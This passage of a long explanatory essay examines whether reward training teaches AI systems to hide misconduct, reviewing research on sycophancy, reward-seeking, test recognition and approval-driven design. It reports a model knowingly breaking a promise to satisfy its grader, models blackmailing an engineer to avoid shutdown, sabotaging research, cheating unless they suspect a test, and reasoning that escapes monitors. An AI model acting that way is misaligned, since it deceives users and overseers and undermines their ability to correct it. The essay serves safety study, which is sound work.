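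Byrnes's other comparison handles this point better. Someone who likes good scones and buys a bad one still believes that good ones exist, and looks more carefully at the next one. Similarly, he expects an AGI that has fallen for a honeypot to learn more about which opportunities are false, while still liking the idea of a real one. But the comparison assumes that the AGI has already enjoyed some breaches that nobody noticed, and early and frequent honeypots would make these rarer.

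### Training for the short term

An AGI might have no use for a secret copy of itself if it cared only about its next task. One proposal, Myopic Optimization from Non-myopic Approval (MONA), aims for this. A supervisor judges how promising each step looks for the long run, and the AGI gets its reward for that step immediately. It gets no more reward if the step later helps in a way the supervisor did not foresee. Byrnes rejects MONA mainly because he thinks it would not produce a sufficiently capable AGI.

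Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher at Google DeepMind, argued in comments on Byrnes's post that even ordinary training has a similar limit. A system's rewards depend on what it did over some limited period, so training should favour secret power-seeking only if it pays off within that period. The period is fairly short at present, but another reader expected it to grow to a year, ten years or more, because many of the most valuable jobs take that long.

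Byrnes replied that people plan far beyond anything their past rewards have covered, and gave the example of his ten-year-old son, who has a thirty-year career plan. The example is weak because Byrnes himself thinks people usually pursue long plans for the pride they feel now, which comes from Approval Reward. An AGI without that drive would need some other reason to start. A better example is the diner from the first section, who enjoys one meal and works out how to return. She doesn't need Approval Reward to make a plan she has never tried, though her plan covers days rather than decades.

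Byrnes had also suggested that training meant to produce only short-term desires might produce long-term ones by accident. Shah answered that if this was Byrnes's main argument, he should conclude only that scheming might happen, not that the approach was doomed. Byrnes agreed that the point was secondary and moved it to a footnote.

### Overseers that improve with the learner

In 2022 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano said he was most optimistic about reinforcement learning with a reward function that gets smarter alongside the system in training. Byrnes takes this to mean that AI assistants would help people catch sneaky behaviour. Byrnes originally replied that the assistants would be imperfect and would start scheming too.

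Shah objected to both points. He said the assistants do not need to be perfect, only good enough that the AGI cannot systematically exploit them, which is still difficult. He also accused Byrnes of treating the AGI as perfectly capable while assuming its overseers would be flawed. To keep the assistants from becoming schemers, he suggested that developers could start with a trustworthy human overseer and use each trustworthy assistant to help train the next, though he did not claim this would clearly work.

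Byrnes accepted the second objection and rewrote that part of his post, though he doubts the scheme for other reasons. He now grants that assistants might stop an equally powerful AGI from going too far from flattery toward manipulation, or from leaving out a minor problem toward covering its tracks. He still thinks the AGI would want to escape if it were certain of getting away with it.

Shah's argument is strong as a claim about what the AGI would do. In the worked example, supervisors remove the incentive to skip safe tests by catching just over a fifth of the skips. Catching breaches might also affect what the AGI wants. If the supervisors miss some breaches but the AGI cannot predict which ones, credit assignment has no feature of those breaches to reward, and "never skip a test" may fit the evidence as well as any other rule. But if the supervisors reliably miss one kind of breach,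 the AGI can learn to prefer that kind. Byrnes and Shah therefore disagree mostly about how predictable the supervisors' mistakes would be.

Companies have a strong reason to correct dishonesty that their customers notice. Byrnes thinks this will not solve the problem, because companies can't train away lies that nobody has detected. After enough corrections, most of the remaining lies will be well hidden.

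Another of his readers suggested a cautious reward function, which would estimate its uncertainty about each plan and subtract, say, five times that amount from the plan's score. A strange plan that scored 10 with an uncertainty of 3 would get 10 − 15 = −5. If a small, safe trial reduced the uncertainty to 1, the plan would get 10 − 5 = 5. The AGI would then have a reason to test its unusual ideas before acting on them, whereas Byrnes thinks that simply penalising everything unfamiliar would prevent it from having any. But this works only if the uncertainty estimate is high when the reward function may be wrong. A well-hidden lie would look like an ordinary honest report, so the reward function would subtract very little from its score.

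### Does the AGI have to want reward?

Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that trained agents do not want reward by default. He imagines someone pressing a button to reward a robot for putting rubbish in a bin. The reward strengthens the thoughts that led the robot to recognise the rubbish and pick it up. If the robot later learns about the button, it has no obvious reason to seize it. Pressing the button would make the robot more likely to press it again, but nothing in its training has made it want that.

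Byrnes largely accepts this distinction. In a reply to a reader of *Reward Function Design*, he says that reinforcement learning may or may not produce agents that know or care about their reward function. His argument about detection does not require the AGI to want reward. An AGI could sincerely want to write a good scientific paper and still find that a secret copy of itself would help. He expects, though, that it would care more about impressing the people who grade the paper.

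Turner's argument does bear on the fourth step, because it implies that a reward's effect depends on what the AGI is thinking when it gets the reward. If the AGI skipped a test while thinking "nobody checks this one", the reward will strengthen that thought, but if it ran the test because it wanted to find faults, the reward will strengthen that desire instead. An AGI that came to care about finding faults before it could recognise unchecked tests might never try skipping one.

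An AGI might even protect its honesty deliberately. Many people avoid addictive drugs because they don't want to become addicted, and some alcoholics take disulfiram, which makes them ill if they drink. Both groups act on desires they already have and forgo a reward they could easily get. Byrnes accepts that an AGI could guard its desires in the same way, but doubts that those desires would be good. Flattery and convenient omissions would earn it rewards from the start of training, before it understood how those rewards were changing it. Turner gives a good reason not to assume that an AGI would crave reward, but not much reason to expect it to be honest after its supervisors have rewarded it for deceiving them.

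In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), Byrnes attributes this problem to how some AI systems, including a possible artificial superintelligence (ASI), choose actions. If a system searches for whatever actions best achieve a goal, "it's good if the human is happy" can lead it to drug the human, and "it's bad to lie" can become "it's bad to get caught lying". He thinks today's language models are mostly different because they got their abilities by imitating people, although that is partly an empirical question about existing models.

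A reader replied that a model trained to imitate humans might keep human-like goals as reinforcement learning made it more capable. Byrnes expects imitation to have less influence as the system goes further beyond what people have already worked out. This prediction is about systems that nobody has built yet, and it bears more on how much of an AGI's character would survive later training than on what a single reward would teach.

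### Fooling a reward that reads thoughts

One of Byrnes's readers objected that if behaviourist rewards teach an AGI to hide its conduct, rewards that depend on its thoughts might teach it to hide its thoughts. A programmer cannot write "sincerity" into a reward function, so the function would have to rely on some internal sign of it. The AGI could then learn to produce the sign without being sincere, just as it might learn to write a convincing report of a test it never ran.

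People sometimes choose a kinder word for what they are doing. Someone who would feel ashamed of stealing from her employer may tell herself she is "rounding up" her expenses. Similarly, if a reward function punished the AGI for thinking about skipping a test, the AGI might come to think of skipping it as "setting priorities". Thoughts that avoided the penalty would become more common, even if the AGI never planned to deceive anyone.

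Byrnes partly agrees, noting that the argument applies to at least some thought-based rewards, such as a reward for curiosity, which he thinks makes it harder to give an AGI good motives. He also says he has not explained in detail why human social drives escape the problem. His best suggestion so far is the detector that stops learning when nobody is there, so that experience cannot teach it that harming absent people is harmless. But while the detector is not learning, it also cannot learn to recognise a new disguise, so an AGI that kept inventing ways to describe its conduct to itself could eventually find one that the detector missed.

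## Do AI systems trained on human approval come to pursue it?

The AGI in Byrnes's argument is hypothetical, but companies already train language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, on people's opinions of their answers. Researchers can also save copies of these models at different stages of training and change what each copy believes about whoever is judging it, which nobody could do with the girl at the piano.

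### Imitation first, ratings later

A language model starts by imitating people. It learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text, most of it by human writers, and then copies examples of good answers. Only after that do people rate it, usually by comparing two of its answers to the same question and picking the better one. They cannot judge every answer, so developers train a second program, called a reward model, to predict their choices. It gives each answer a score, and in the usual version:

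chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If answer A scores 1 point more than answer B, there is a 73% chance that people prefer A, and a 2-point lead raises that to 88%. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring kinds of answer more common. Many models also go through reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can mark, such as writing code that must pass tests.

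Unlike the girl, a language model does not start out with a brain that turns praise into a reward, but it was trained on countless examples of people who want to be liked, such as employees who flatter their managers and guests who praise bad cooking. So if a chatbot tells someone that her dull poem is wonderful, it may be copying how such people talk, or it may have learned from its ratings that compliments score well.

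The ratings also reach the model differently. The girl's father praises her in person, while a chatbot's score comes from a program that predicts what strangers would prefer. In most products, training ends before the conversation starts, so a user who thanks the chatbot does not reward it unless the company later uses that conversation for training.

### Flattering the user

Human ratings can teach a system to create a false impression even if it knows nothing about people. In 2017, OpenAI and DeepMind used human judgements to train a robot to grasp objects. The robot learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp the object. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the picture, which helped people judge depth.

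Chatbots create false impressions mostly through sycophancy, telling people what pleases them at the expense of what is true or useful. To measure this, Ethan Perez and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic gave models short biographies of imaginary users in 2022, then asked questions on which those users would have a view. On questions about philosophy and language research, the largest models agreed with the user more than 90% of the time. Models with no training on human ratings agreed about as often as models with a lot of that training, so much of the sycophancy seems to have come from imitation.

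A year later Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, also at Anthropic, found that ratings encouraged it too. In a large collection of human comparisons, agreement with the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred. The researchers also tested a reward model, which scored an answer endorsing a common misconception higher than a brief correction 95% of the time. The correction usually scored higher if it also explained the mistake, but for the hardest misconceptions the false answer still scored higher 45% of the time. People who cannot check an answer will sometimes reward a false one, as the girl's father did when he heard the neighbour's piano.

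In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that flattered people and endorsed their bad ideas. The company began to withdraw it three days later. It said that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had probably weakened another reward that had kept sycophancy in check. Before the release, some expert testers had thought the model seemed slightly off, but the users who tried it liked it.

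In a 2026 study, Myra Cheng and colleagues found that eleven models available in 2025 endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In their experiments, people who discussed a quarrel with a flattering chatbot became surer that they were right and less willing to make up. They also trusted the flattering chatbot more than a blunter one, so a company that trains on users' ratings has to counteract those ratings to remove the flattery.

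These studies show that approval can make flattery more common, but a flattering model may not be pursuing approval. In *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, Meinke (2026) distinguishes reward-hacking from reward-seeking, which people often confuse. Reward-hacking means getting a high reward by doing something the designers did not intend. Reward-seeking means working out what would earn a high reward and acting on it. A well-known program for a boat-racing game learned to spin in circles collecting points, which was reward-hacking, but it had no concept of reward. A model that decides not to cheat on a coding task because a grader would probably notice is reward-seeking without reward-hacking. The robot hand, like the boat program, was reward-hacking without reward-seeking. A sycophantic chatbot may or may not be reward-seeking, and nobody can tell from the flattery alone.

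### Changing what the grader wants

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's o3 a test like the one the girl faced when her father laughed at her scruples. They took copies from four stages of a long reinforcement learning run meant only to make the model more capable, with no safety training. They then changed what each copy believed about its grader, the automated process that scores its work.

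The researchers generated thousands of fake memos, news articles and blog posts in which the grader liked one thing and somebody else liked the opposite, and trained the model to predict this text. If they had just told the model what the grader liked, it might have disbelieved them or guessed that it was being tested. The documents never showed an AI acting on these preferences, so the model had no behaviour to copy.

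Setting the grader against somebody else was necessary because a model that learned only that the grader liked double quotation marks in code might assume that users liked them too. The researchers therefore trained a second copy on the reverse preferences and compared the two:

gap = share of programs with double quotes when the grader likes them and users don't − share when users like them and the grader doesn't

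A model that ignores both preferences has a gap of about zero, and one that always sides with the grader has a gap of 100 percentage points. Højmark and colleagues repeated this for three features of coding style, and set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. On average over 14 coding tests, the models sided with the grader against each opponent more at the end of the run than at the beginning. The gaps changed much less when the grader was not involved, such as when users disagreed with the leadership.

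Quotation marks have no moral importance, so the researchers ran another experiment on honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, and then found that it needed the tool to finish its task. Some copies had learned that the grader rewarded finishing at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and others had learned the reverse. They broke the promise this often:

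| Stage of training | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

After more training, the model's honesty depended much more on what it thought the grader wanted, and it largely disregarded the leadership's wishes. In one example that the researchers picked out, the model wrote "This is explicit deception: a broken promise with the supervisor", and then used the tool. But when the late version believed that the grader rewarded honesty, it kept its promise more reliably than the early one, so a supervisor who saw only those results would think that its character had improved. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, gave similar results.

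Højmark and colleagues also checked their method on models whose aims they knew. They trained one model to please graders, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method mostly identified which was which, but the user-pleasing model leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four tests. Another organisation, Redwood Research, had trained an open model to cheat on coding tests. On one feature of coding style, that model's average gap in favour of the grader was 33 points before this training and 86 after.

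The main result still comes from one training run of one model, on short programming tasks. Training on fake documents may also have changed the copies in ways nobody intended, although this would not easily explain why the late copies changed so much more than the early ones. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) describes an attempt by a participant on an AI safety course to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published copies from before and after reinforcement learning. The participant did not find the effect. Olmo 3 may not have become a reward-seeker, perhaps because its training was different. Or the documents may not have worked on it. Højmark and colleagues had to adjust theirs many times, and they warn that a negative result on a new model would be hard to interpret.

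The grader in these experiments is also a program, and the late model acted against what people wanted when it sided with the grader over users and OpenAI's leadership. This is evidence that a model can learn to pursue a high score from whatever grades it, but it gives little evidence about whether the model would value being liked. The method also cannot distinguish a model that wants a high score for its own sake from one that wants it for some further purpose, such as avoiding changes to its goals.

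### When reward-seeking spreads

Researchers have begun to predict which habits reinforcement learning will strengthen. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) borrows an idea from population genetics, in which a trait's spread depends on how common it already is and how much advantage it brings. Each batch of training strengthens a habit roughly as follows:

push = learning constant × share of attempts that show the habit × its average advantage in reward

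Suppose 20% of a model's answers flatter the user, with an advantage of 0.5, while 1% use a cleverer trick with an advantage of 1. With a learning constant of 1, multiplying frequency by advantage gives flattery a push of 0.1 and the trick a push of 0.01. The trick earns more reward per use, but flattery spreads ten times as fast at first because the model already learned it from human text. Geodesic, a research group that studies how a model's starting point affects its later training, calls this kind of process "rich-get-richer". The Beam developers found that frequency and advantage together predicted the results of training better than starting frequency alone.

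This seems to protect an AI that rarely thinks about its grader, but *Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model to argue that varied training can remove the protection. Suppose an AI makes 100 attempts at programming tasks. On each kind of task, 10% of its attempts use a habit that works only on that kind, and 1% of all its attempts involve working out what the grader wants. Both approaches give the same advantage.

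| Kinds of task | Total push on each narrow habit | Total push on reasoning about the grader |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 1 |

With more than ten kinds of task, training encourages reasoning about the grader more than any single habit, if what the model learns about graders on one task carries over to the rest. If only 0.1% of attempts had involved such reasoning, this would have taken more than 100 kinds of task. Similarly, *Physics of RL* finds that reward-seeking can start out much rarer and still take over if the training is varied enough.

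Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, presents a more general framework for measuring what makes a trait more or less common during training. It too predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computing, will favour strategies that work everywhere. The team has tested the framework on several models.

But a model that tries to do what its users meant will also do well on many kinds of task, and if the graders make no mistakes it will earn as much reward as a model that seeks reward. Varied training should therefore favour both strategies over narrow tricks. It favours reward-seeking over good intentions only when graders reward something other than what people wanted. Byrnes's argument about undetected lies depends on the same mismatch.

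### Training on reasons

Developers can also train a model on text that explains why an answer is good. Anthropic tried this after it found that models from several companies sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas, for instance by blackmailing an engineer who was about to shut them down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, trained copies of an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, on different sets of examples and tested them on three such dilemmas:

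| What the researchers added to the training | How often the model misbehaved |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 22% |
| Examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 15% |
| Examples in which the AI also discusses its values | About 3% |
| Nearly three times as many of those examples | About 1% |
| Advice to people who face ethical dilemmas | About 1% |
| The same kind of advice, without a final rewrite to fit Anthropic's principles | 19% |

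Training on the examples in the second row helped only a little, even though every one showed the right behaviour. The results were even worse when the researchers instead chose examples with the program that scored answers in Anthropic's ordinary training. The advice worked best for its size, with less than a twentieth as much text as the largest set of examples. In the advice, a person faced the dilemma and the AI only gave an opinion.

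Training on situations close to the test also had a drawback, because it mainly removed the evidence of a problem. After Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas of this kind, its rate of blackmail fell almost to zero. But in very different situations, it misbehaved far more often than later models whose training relied on broader methods.

These results resemble the finding that children left alone follow rules better when an adult has explained them, but the likeness may be superficial. Nobody knows whether a language model has anything like the sympathy that Hoffman thought explanations rely on. A simpler possibility is that explanations clarify which rule to learn. An example of an AI declining to blackmail an engineer fits many rules, such as "never threaten people" or "leave engineers alone", and an explanation eliminates most of them. Turing similarly expected a teacher's words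 to give a pupil more information than rewards could. The examples with reasons may also have been better in other ways, since the researchers produced them by giving the model extra instructions about how to behave.

Most of these experiments trained the model to imitate text, without using rewards. Kutasov and colleagues did find that the benefits of a related method, training on documents about Anthropic's principles, survived reinforcement learning. But that reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour, so it pushed the model in the same direction as the documents. They do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its rewards encouraged cheating.

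Rewards can also teach good conduct that carries over beyond the training. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, rewarded an OpenAI model for traits such as honesty in realistic situations. The model improved on dozens of tests, including some in areas the training had not covered, and the improvement lasted through attempts to make the model misbehave. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, repeated this with their own training data and got similar results on one open model but much weaker ones on others. They suspect their data was not good enough for the newer models, which also had less room to improve.

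Jack Lindsey, who studies the inner workings of Anthropic's models, is less encouraged. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), he judges that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. His judgement draws on wider experience than one set of fictional dilemmas, but it is not a measurement that others can check.

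Some of Kutasov and colleagues' own results support him. Claude Sonnet 4 was much more likely to sabotage research in a fictional scenario when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. Even after training on Anthropic's principles, models answered differently when the researchers asked what Claude thinks than when they asked what "you" think. The good conduct seems to belong partly to a character the model plays, and to weaken when something draws the model out of that role. In people, Kelman's identification depends on reminders in a similar way.

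### Models that suspect a test

A language model may recognise a test without being told. When Højmark and colleagues simply described a conflict between a grader and users, some models sided with the users because they thought graders would reward that. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 treated the conflict as a test and wrote its code the way users wanted. In a naive experiment, these models would have counted as loyal to users, even though at least some of them were trying to score well.

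Recognition of this kind can make a model look better without changing how it behaves in real use. Suppose it cheats on 20% of tasks unless it thinks it is in a test, when it never cheats:

recognises 90% of tests: it cheats in 0.1 × 20% = 2% of tests

recognises 99% of tests: it cheats in 0.01 × 20% = 0.2% of tests

The AI system's test record has improved tenfold, but it still cheats on 20% of real tasks. Training it on more tests could produce the same improvement just by teaching it to recognize tests.

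Suspicion can also have the opposite effect. Kutasov and colleagues think that Claude sometimes took a fictional dilemma as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved like an AI in science fiction. If so, a model might blackmail an imaginary engineer but not a real one. They trained only models whose earlier training text predated the published dilemmas, so none could have read about this test. The models could still have noticed that the situation looked artificial.

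One remedy is to read what the model writes while it reasons. In tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, the o3 copies openly discussed their grader in about 30% of cases but acted on the grader's wishes in about 40%, so their written reasoning did not reveal everything. Højmark and colleagues also cite an Anthropic study that looked for signs of reasoning about graders in Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity. It found them in about 5% of training episodes, including some where neither the task nor the model's writing mentioned grading.

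Models' written reasoning is likely to become less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than an earlier model's. Changing a model's beliefs through training avoids some of these problems, because the test need not mention any preferences. But a sufficiently capable model might notice that the beliefs had been planted and hide how it would otherwise have acted on them.

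### From language models to an AGI trained by reward

Byrnes's hypothetical AGI would get most of its abilities from reinforcement learning instead of human text, so the encouraging results, which depend heavily on imitation, apply to it less well than the rest of this evidence. Advice about ethical dilemmas could change Claude's conduct so easily because Claude had already been trained on a great deal of writing about ethics, including how decent people behave. A system that had learned mainly by trial and error might understand the same advice but, like Kelly's scholar of Sparta, not be inclined to follow it.

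The o3 result depends less on imitation, since the early and late copies had read much the same text and differed mainly in how much reinforcement learning they had received. If that training can make a model attend more to its grader even after it has learned from so much human writing, there is no obvious reason to expect a smaller effect in a system that never learned from human writing. However, human text may have helped the o3 copies become reward-seekers by teaching them what graders are. An AGI without that text would have to learn this for itself, which would probably delay reward-seeking but is unlikely to prevent it in a system capable enough to count as an AGI.

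People who think today's models behave well can therefore still worry about later ones. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, called most current language models "pretty well aligned" in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), but said he remained very worried about the future.

Language models could provide better evidence as developers train them more by reward. Researchers could repeat Højmark and colleagues' experiment on several models, training each with more and more reinforcement learning and varying how often its graders make mistakes. If reward-seeking grew in nearly every case, even with accurate graders, reward itself would seem to be the cause, and an AGI trained mainly by reward would be more likely to seek it. If reward-seeking grew only when graders often made mistakes, developers would have a strong reason to spend more on checking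 grades.

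## Could an AGI be given a human-like approval drive, and would it last?

If rewarding an AGI for visible good conduct would teach it only to avoid getting caught, its designers might instead try to give it the drive that makes the girl at the piano care what her father thinks of her. Byrnes has worked on this possibility for years and does not expect the drive to appear by accident.

### Would an AGI have the drive anyway?

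In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (December 2025), Byrnes says that whether an AGI would have a human-like approval drive depends on how people build it. Language models imitate people, who have the drive, so they already behave to some extent as if they had it. He takes no side on whether this behavior would last in much more powerful models, because he doesn't expect language models to become AGI. An AGI built on reinforcement learning would have no Approval Reward unless programmers wrote it into the reward function, and nobody yet knows how to do that.

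Byrnes thinks this explains much of the dispute over how hard it will be to give an AGI good motives. Pessimists, including Byrnes, picture agents without an approval drive. Optimists look at people and chatbots, which both act as though approval matters, and expect the same of later AIs. Christiano, for example, has argued that if normal people were trying to help some creatures and found that the creatures hated it, they would try another way. Byrnes agrees, but thinks people do this because of Approval Reward. An AGI that lacked it and wanted to cure cancer might treat patients' objections like any other obstacle.

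The two sides also disagree about institutions. Byrnes estimates that roughly 99% of people want to follow norms and to punish those who break them. Suppose a corrupt official needs two randomly chosen colleagues to ignore his corruption. If 99% of colleagues are honest, the chance that both are dishonest is 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000. If only half are honest, the chance is one in four. Byrnes expects that no AGIs will hold such norms by default, so rules that work well among people might fail among AGIs.

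One of Byrnes's readers suggested that an intelligent agent might come to seek approval even without an approval drive, because doing what the community approves of is a sensible policy in an unpredictable world. Someone who tips a waiter she never expects to see again may be glad she did if he later rescues her from a mugger. Byrnes replied that a clever agent also learns when a policy stops being useful. Now that he understands why boots are useful in snow, he sometimes goes out without them. An AGI that understood why approval was useful could ignore approval whenever it wasn't useful, as the software-testing AGI learned to skip only the tests nobody checked.

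Another reader asked why evolution gave people the approval drive if planning could serve the same purpose. Byrnes thinks people are too bad at planning for that. People who cannot feel pain are often careless about injuries, even though they know they will be worse off later. Similarly, people who had to work out the long-term value of each friendship might neglect their friends. If he is right, the drive makes up for a human weakness that a capable AGI may not have.

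*The Preference Fulfillment Hypothesis* gives a different reason for hope. People constantly simulate how others would react, and often enjoy doing what they expect others, even strangers, to like. An AI that simulated people well enough to follow their instructions might therefore acquire some wish to please them. But people also use their understanding of others against them, as Byrnes pointed out to a reader who suspected that social understanding and empathy go together. For example, people lock prisons because they understand that the prisoners want to get out.

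The philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks a safe AI may not need human-like motives. In his view, it mainly needs to refuse opportunities to seize power, and it could refuse them for reasons no person would share. Image-recognition programs, for example, make mistakes no person would make but can still be reliable enough to use. He also notes that language models learn what people mean by "honesty" early in their training, which makes the idea more likely to shape their motives. But he thinks relying on strange motives in AIs smarter than people would be extremely dangerous. His point about honesty also applies less to an AGI that learned mostly by trial and error.

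### Agents that follow present approval

In the 2010s, Christiano proposed a different way to use approval. In *Approval directed agents*, he imagined an agent called Arthur and an overseer called Hugh. Before acting, Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each option if he thought about it at length, then takes the option with the highest expected rating. Hugh seldom has to rate anything himself, so he could oversee many agents with little effort.

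Christiano expected this design to fail gently. If Hugh felt apathetic and rated actions carelessly, Arthur would do sloppy work, but would have no mistaken goal to defend against him. However, the ratings still need care. Suppose Arthur wants to drive over a bridge that has a 1% chance of collapsing, and he thinks Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to whichever action is best and 0 to anything else, Arthur will drive:

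driving = 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.99

waiting = 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01

If Hugh instead gives −100 for driving onto a bridge that collapses and 0.9 for waiting, driving has an expected reward of 0.99 − 1 = −0.01, so Arthur will wait.

Arthur can use only ideas that Hugh would recognise as good, so in chess he would play the moves Hugh thought best, even if he could see better ones. Christiano hoped to reduce this problem by letting the hypothetical Hugh think for longer or use assistants and powerful computers. He also worried that Arthur might need goals of his own to predict Hugh well.

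The researcher Abram Demski connected Christiano's idea with wireheading, in which an agent tampers with whatever measures its success. His *Stable Pointers to Value II* (2018) describes an easy version of the problem. An agent that tries to get high scores from a scoring program has a reason to rewrite the program. It wouldn't have that reason if it judged its plans with its current program, because that program gives a low score to the plan of rewriting it.

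In the hard version, the scores come from a person, and the agent has a reason to deceive or manipulate him. Demski's suggestion was that Christiano's agents avoid this in the same way, because the person as he is today judges each plan. If the girl's father could see all of her plans in advance, his ratings might look like this:

| Her plan | How pleased he would be afterwards | How he rates the plan today |
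|---|---|---|
| Practise for ten minutes and admit it | 5 | 5 |
| Play a recording and claim half an hour | 10 | −10 |
| Gradually persuade him that everything she does is wonderful | 12 | −5 |

An agent that wanted the most praise later would choose the last plan, while one that followed his present judgement would choose the first.

Byrnes sees two difficulties. A person considers several plans a second, and an AGI would consider far more, in terms its supervisor could not understand. The AGI would therefore need a learned substitute for the supervisor, and the substitute's judgments might sometimes differ from the supervisor's. The substitute would also be limited to what the supervisor knows, so it could not evaluate a plan for a new kind of nanotechnology that the supervisor had never heard of. Christiano proposed a training method to deal with both difficulties, but Byrnes doubts it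 would work well.

### Alex and the Hugh he imagines

In *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics* (March 2026), Byrnes argues that people do something similar when they act out of pride. In his example, Alex is proud of being honest and would love the approval of Hugh, whom he greatly admires and who thinks honesty is important. If Alex tricked Hugh into thinking he was honest, the real Hugh would be impressed. But Alex has to think about the trick first, and the Hugh he imagines is appalled by it. This makes the plan feel bad immediately, so Alex will probably reject it even if he is sure it would succeed.

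The imagined Hugh is the learned substitute that Demski's scheme needs. He doesn't have to resemble the real Hugh, because Alex responds to what he believes Hugh values. Byrnes grants that Alex might still go through with the trick if he had strong enough reasons. But if human brains can work like this, Byrnes thinks a brain-like AGI might too, with its supervisor in Hugh's place.

The example works only if the imagined Hugh knows about the trick. The girl in the earlier section could picture her father hearing "half an hour" and beaming. Alex could likewise picture Hugh hearing his story, rather than watching him make it up. An AGI would have to imagine a supervisor who always saw the whole plan, and human pride does not guarantee that it would.

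People can also replace the judge they imagine. One of Byrnes's readers had been what he called pathologically selfless, until he deliberately replaced his imagined judge with a fictional character. He began to feel proud of doing things that benefited himself, and the deaths of loved ones hardly affected him. This is one person's account of his own mind, but an AGI might make such a change much more easily than he did.

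Wei Dai, a computer engineer who often writes about AI safety, asked what would keep imagined approval in touch with reality, since nothing corrects the imagined Hugh if he comes to approve of something bad. Dai also said he could not think of anyone working on philosophy or long-term strategy who was motivated mainly by the imagined approval of a fictional or historical character. He thought people doing this work mostly wanted approval from living people.

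Byrnes replied that he was not proposing a plan, and that what most people do matters little to him. He argued that if a few people sometimes act out of pride even when they expect the people they care about most to despise them for it, then brains can do this, and he can try to find out how. He compared himself to the Wright brothers, who learned from soaring birds but did not build an aeroplane that looked like one.

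This explains why he studies such cases, but it doesn't answer Dai. A real supervisor can correct an AGI's idea of what he wants, but the AGI can fool him. If the AGI instead seeks the approval of an imagined supervisor who sees every plan, it can't fool him, but it can't learn anything new from him either.

### Whose approval would count?

Byrnes tried to apply these ideas to an AGI in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026). One worry is that the AGI might care about the wrong things. It might fail to respond to people as people, and be as indifferent to them as most people are to bacteria. Or it might respond to other things as if they were people, and spend resources on the happiness of teddy bears.

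People partly decide whom to care about. Someone may think of bees as little machines until her friends start to worry about them. People shut out another person's suffering when it would be unpleasant to notice. An AGI might similarly shut out its supervisors if their disapproval became a nuisance.

Programmers would have more control over whom the AGI admired than parents have over whom their teenagers admire. They could use software that recognises faces and voices to make particular people's reactions count. The choice of people would be very important, because an AGI that admired only its company's chief executive might take on his prejudices and help him against everyone else.

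The AGI might also not value human approval much. One of Byrnes's readers pointed out that birds have preferences too, but people don't worry about whether birds approve of their lunch. Byrnes replied that whether an AGI would care about human approval would depend on design details that nobody has settled. Another reader asked what would happen if an AI sought approval mainly from copies of itself, whose values might drift away from people's.

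An AGI would also need other social drives besides Approval Reward. Byrnes thinks Sympathy Reward alone, if it were strong enough, could lead an AGI to put everyone on heroin drips to make them happy. He hopes Approval Reward would make it respect people's wishes as well. He would leave out the drives to hurt and provoke enemies, perhaps by programming the AGI to see everyone as a friend. But he admits it might need some capacity for spite to recognise spite in others.

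### Two routes to pride

Giving an AGI the right people to admire would not determine what it was proud of. Byrnes describes two ways a man called Bob might become a proud wine connoisseur. On the "person-first" route, Bob admires people who think connoisseurs are impressive, so he learns about wine and enjoys imagining their approval. On the "desire-first" route, Bob simply loves wine. He comes to admire other people who get excited about it, and then feels proud because he imagines their approval.

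Byrnes expects the person-first route to give an AGI an ordinary desire for status. Hugh would sometimes praise the AGI when it only seemed honest. Such mistakes would teach it to value making a good impression, as with the girl and the neighbour's piano.

Designers could try to let the AGI earn approval honestly at first, then stop that part of its learning before it discovered deception. Byrnes doubts this would work, because he thinks seeming honest is easier to learn than being honest. From the start, the AGI has a reason to learn how it comes across to Hugh, because his immediate reaction depends on it.

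Byrnes prefers the desire-first route. Programmers would make confusion unpleasant for the AGI and understanding delightful. The AGI might then come to admire people who explain things clearly and truthfully, and be proud of doing so itself. Disliking confusion would not be enough without the pride, because even a ruthless AGI would want to understand the world to get its way. Byrnes explains both his own scruples about honesty and his urge to tell people what he has worked out in this way. He admits he may like the idea partly because it is familiar.

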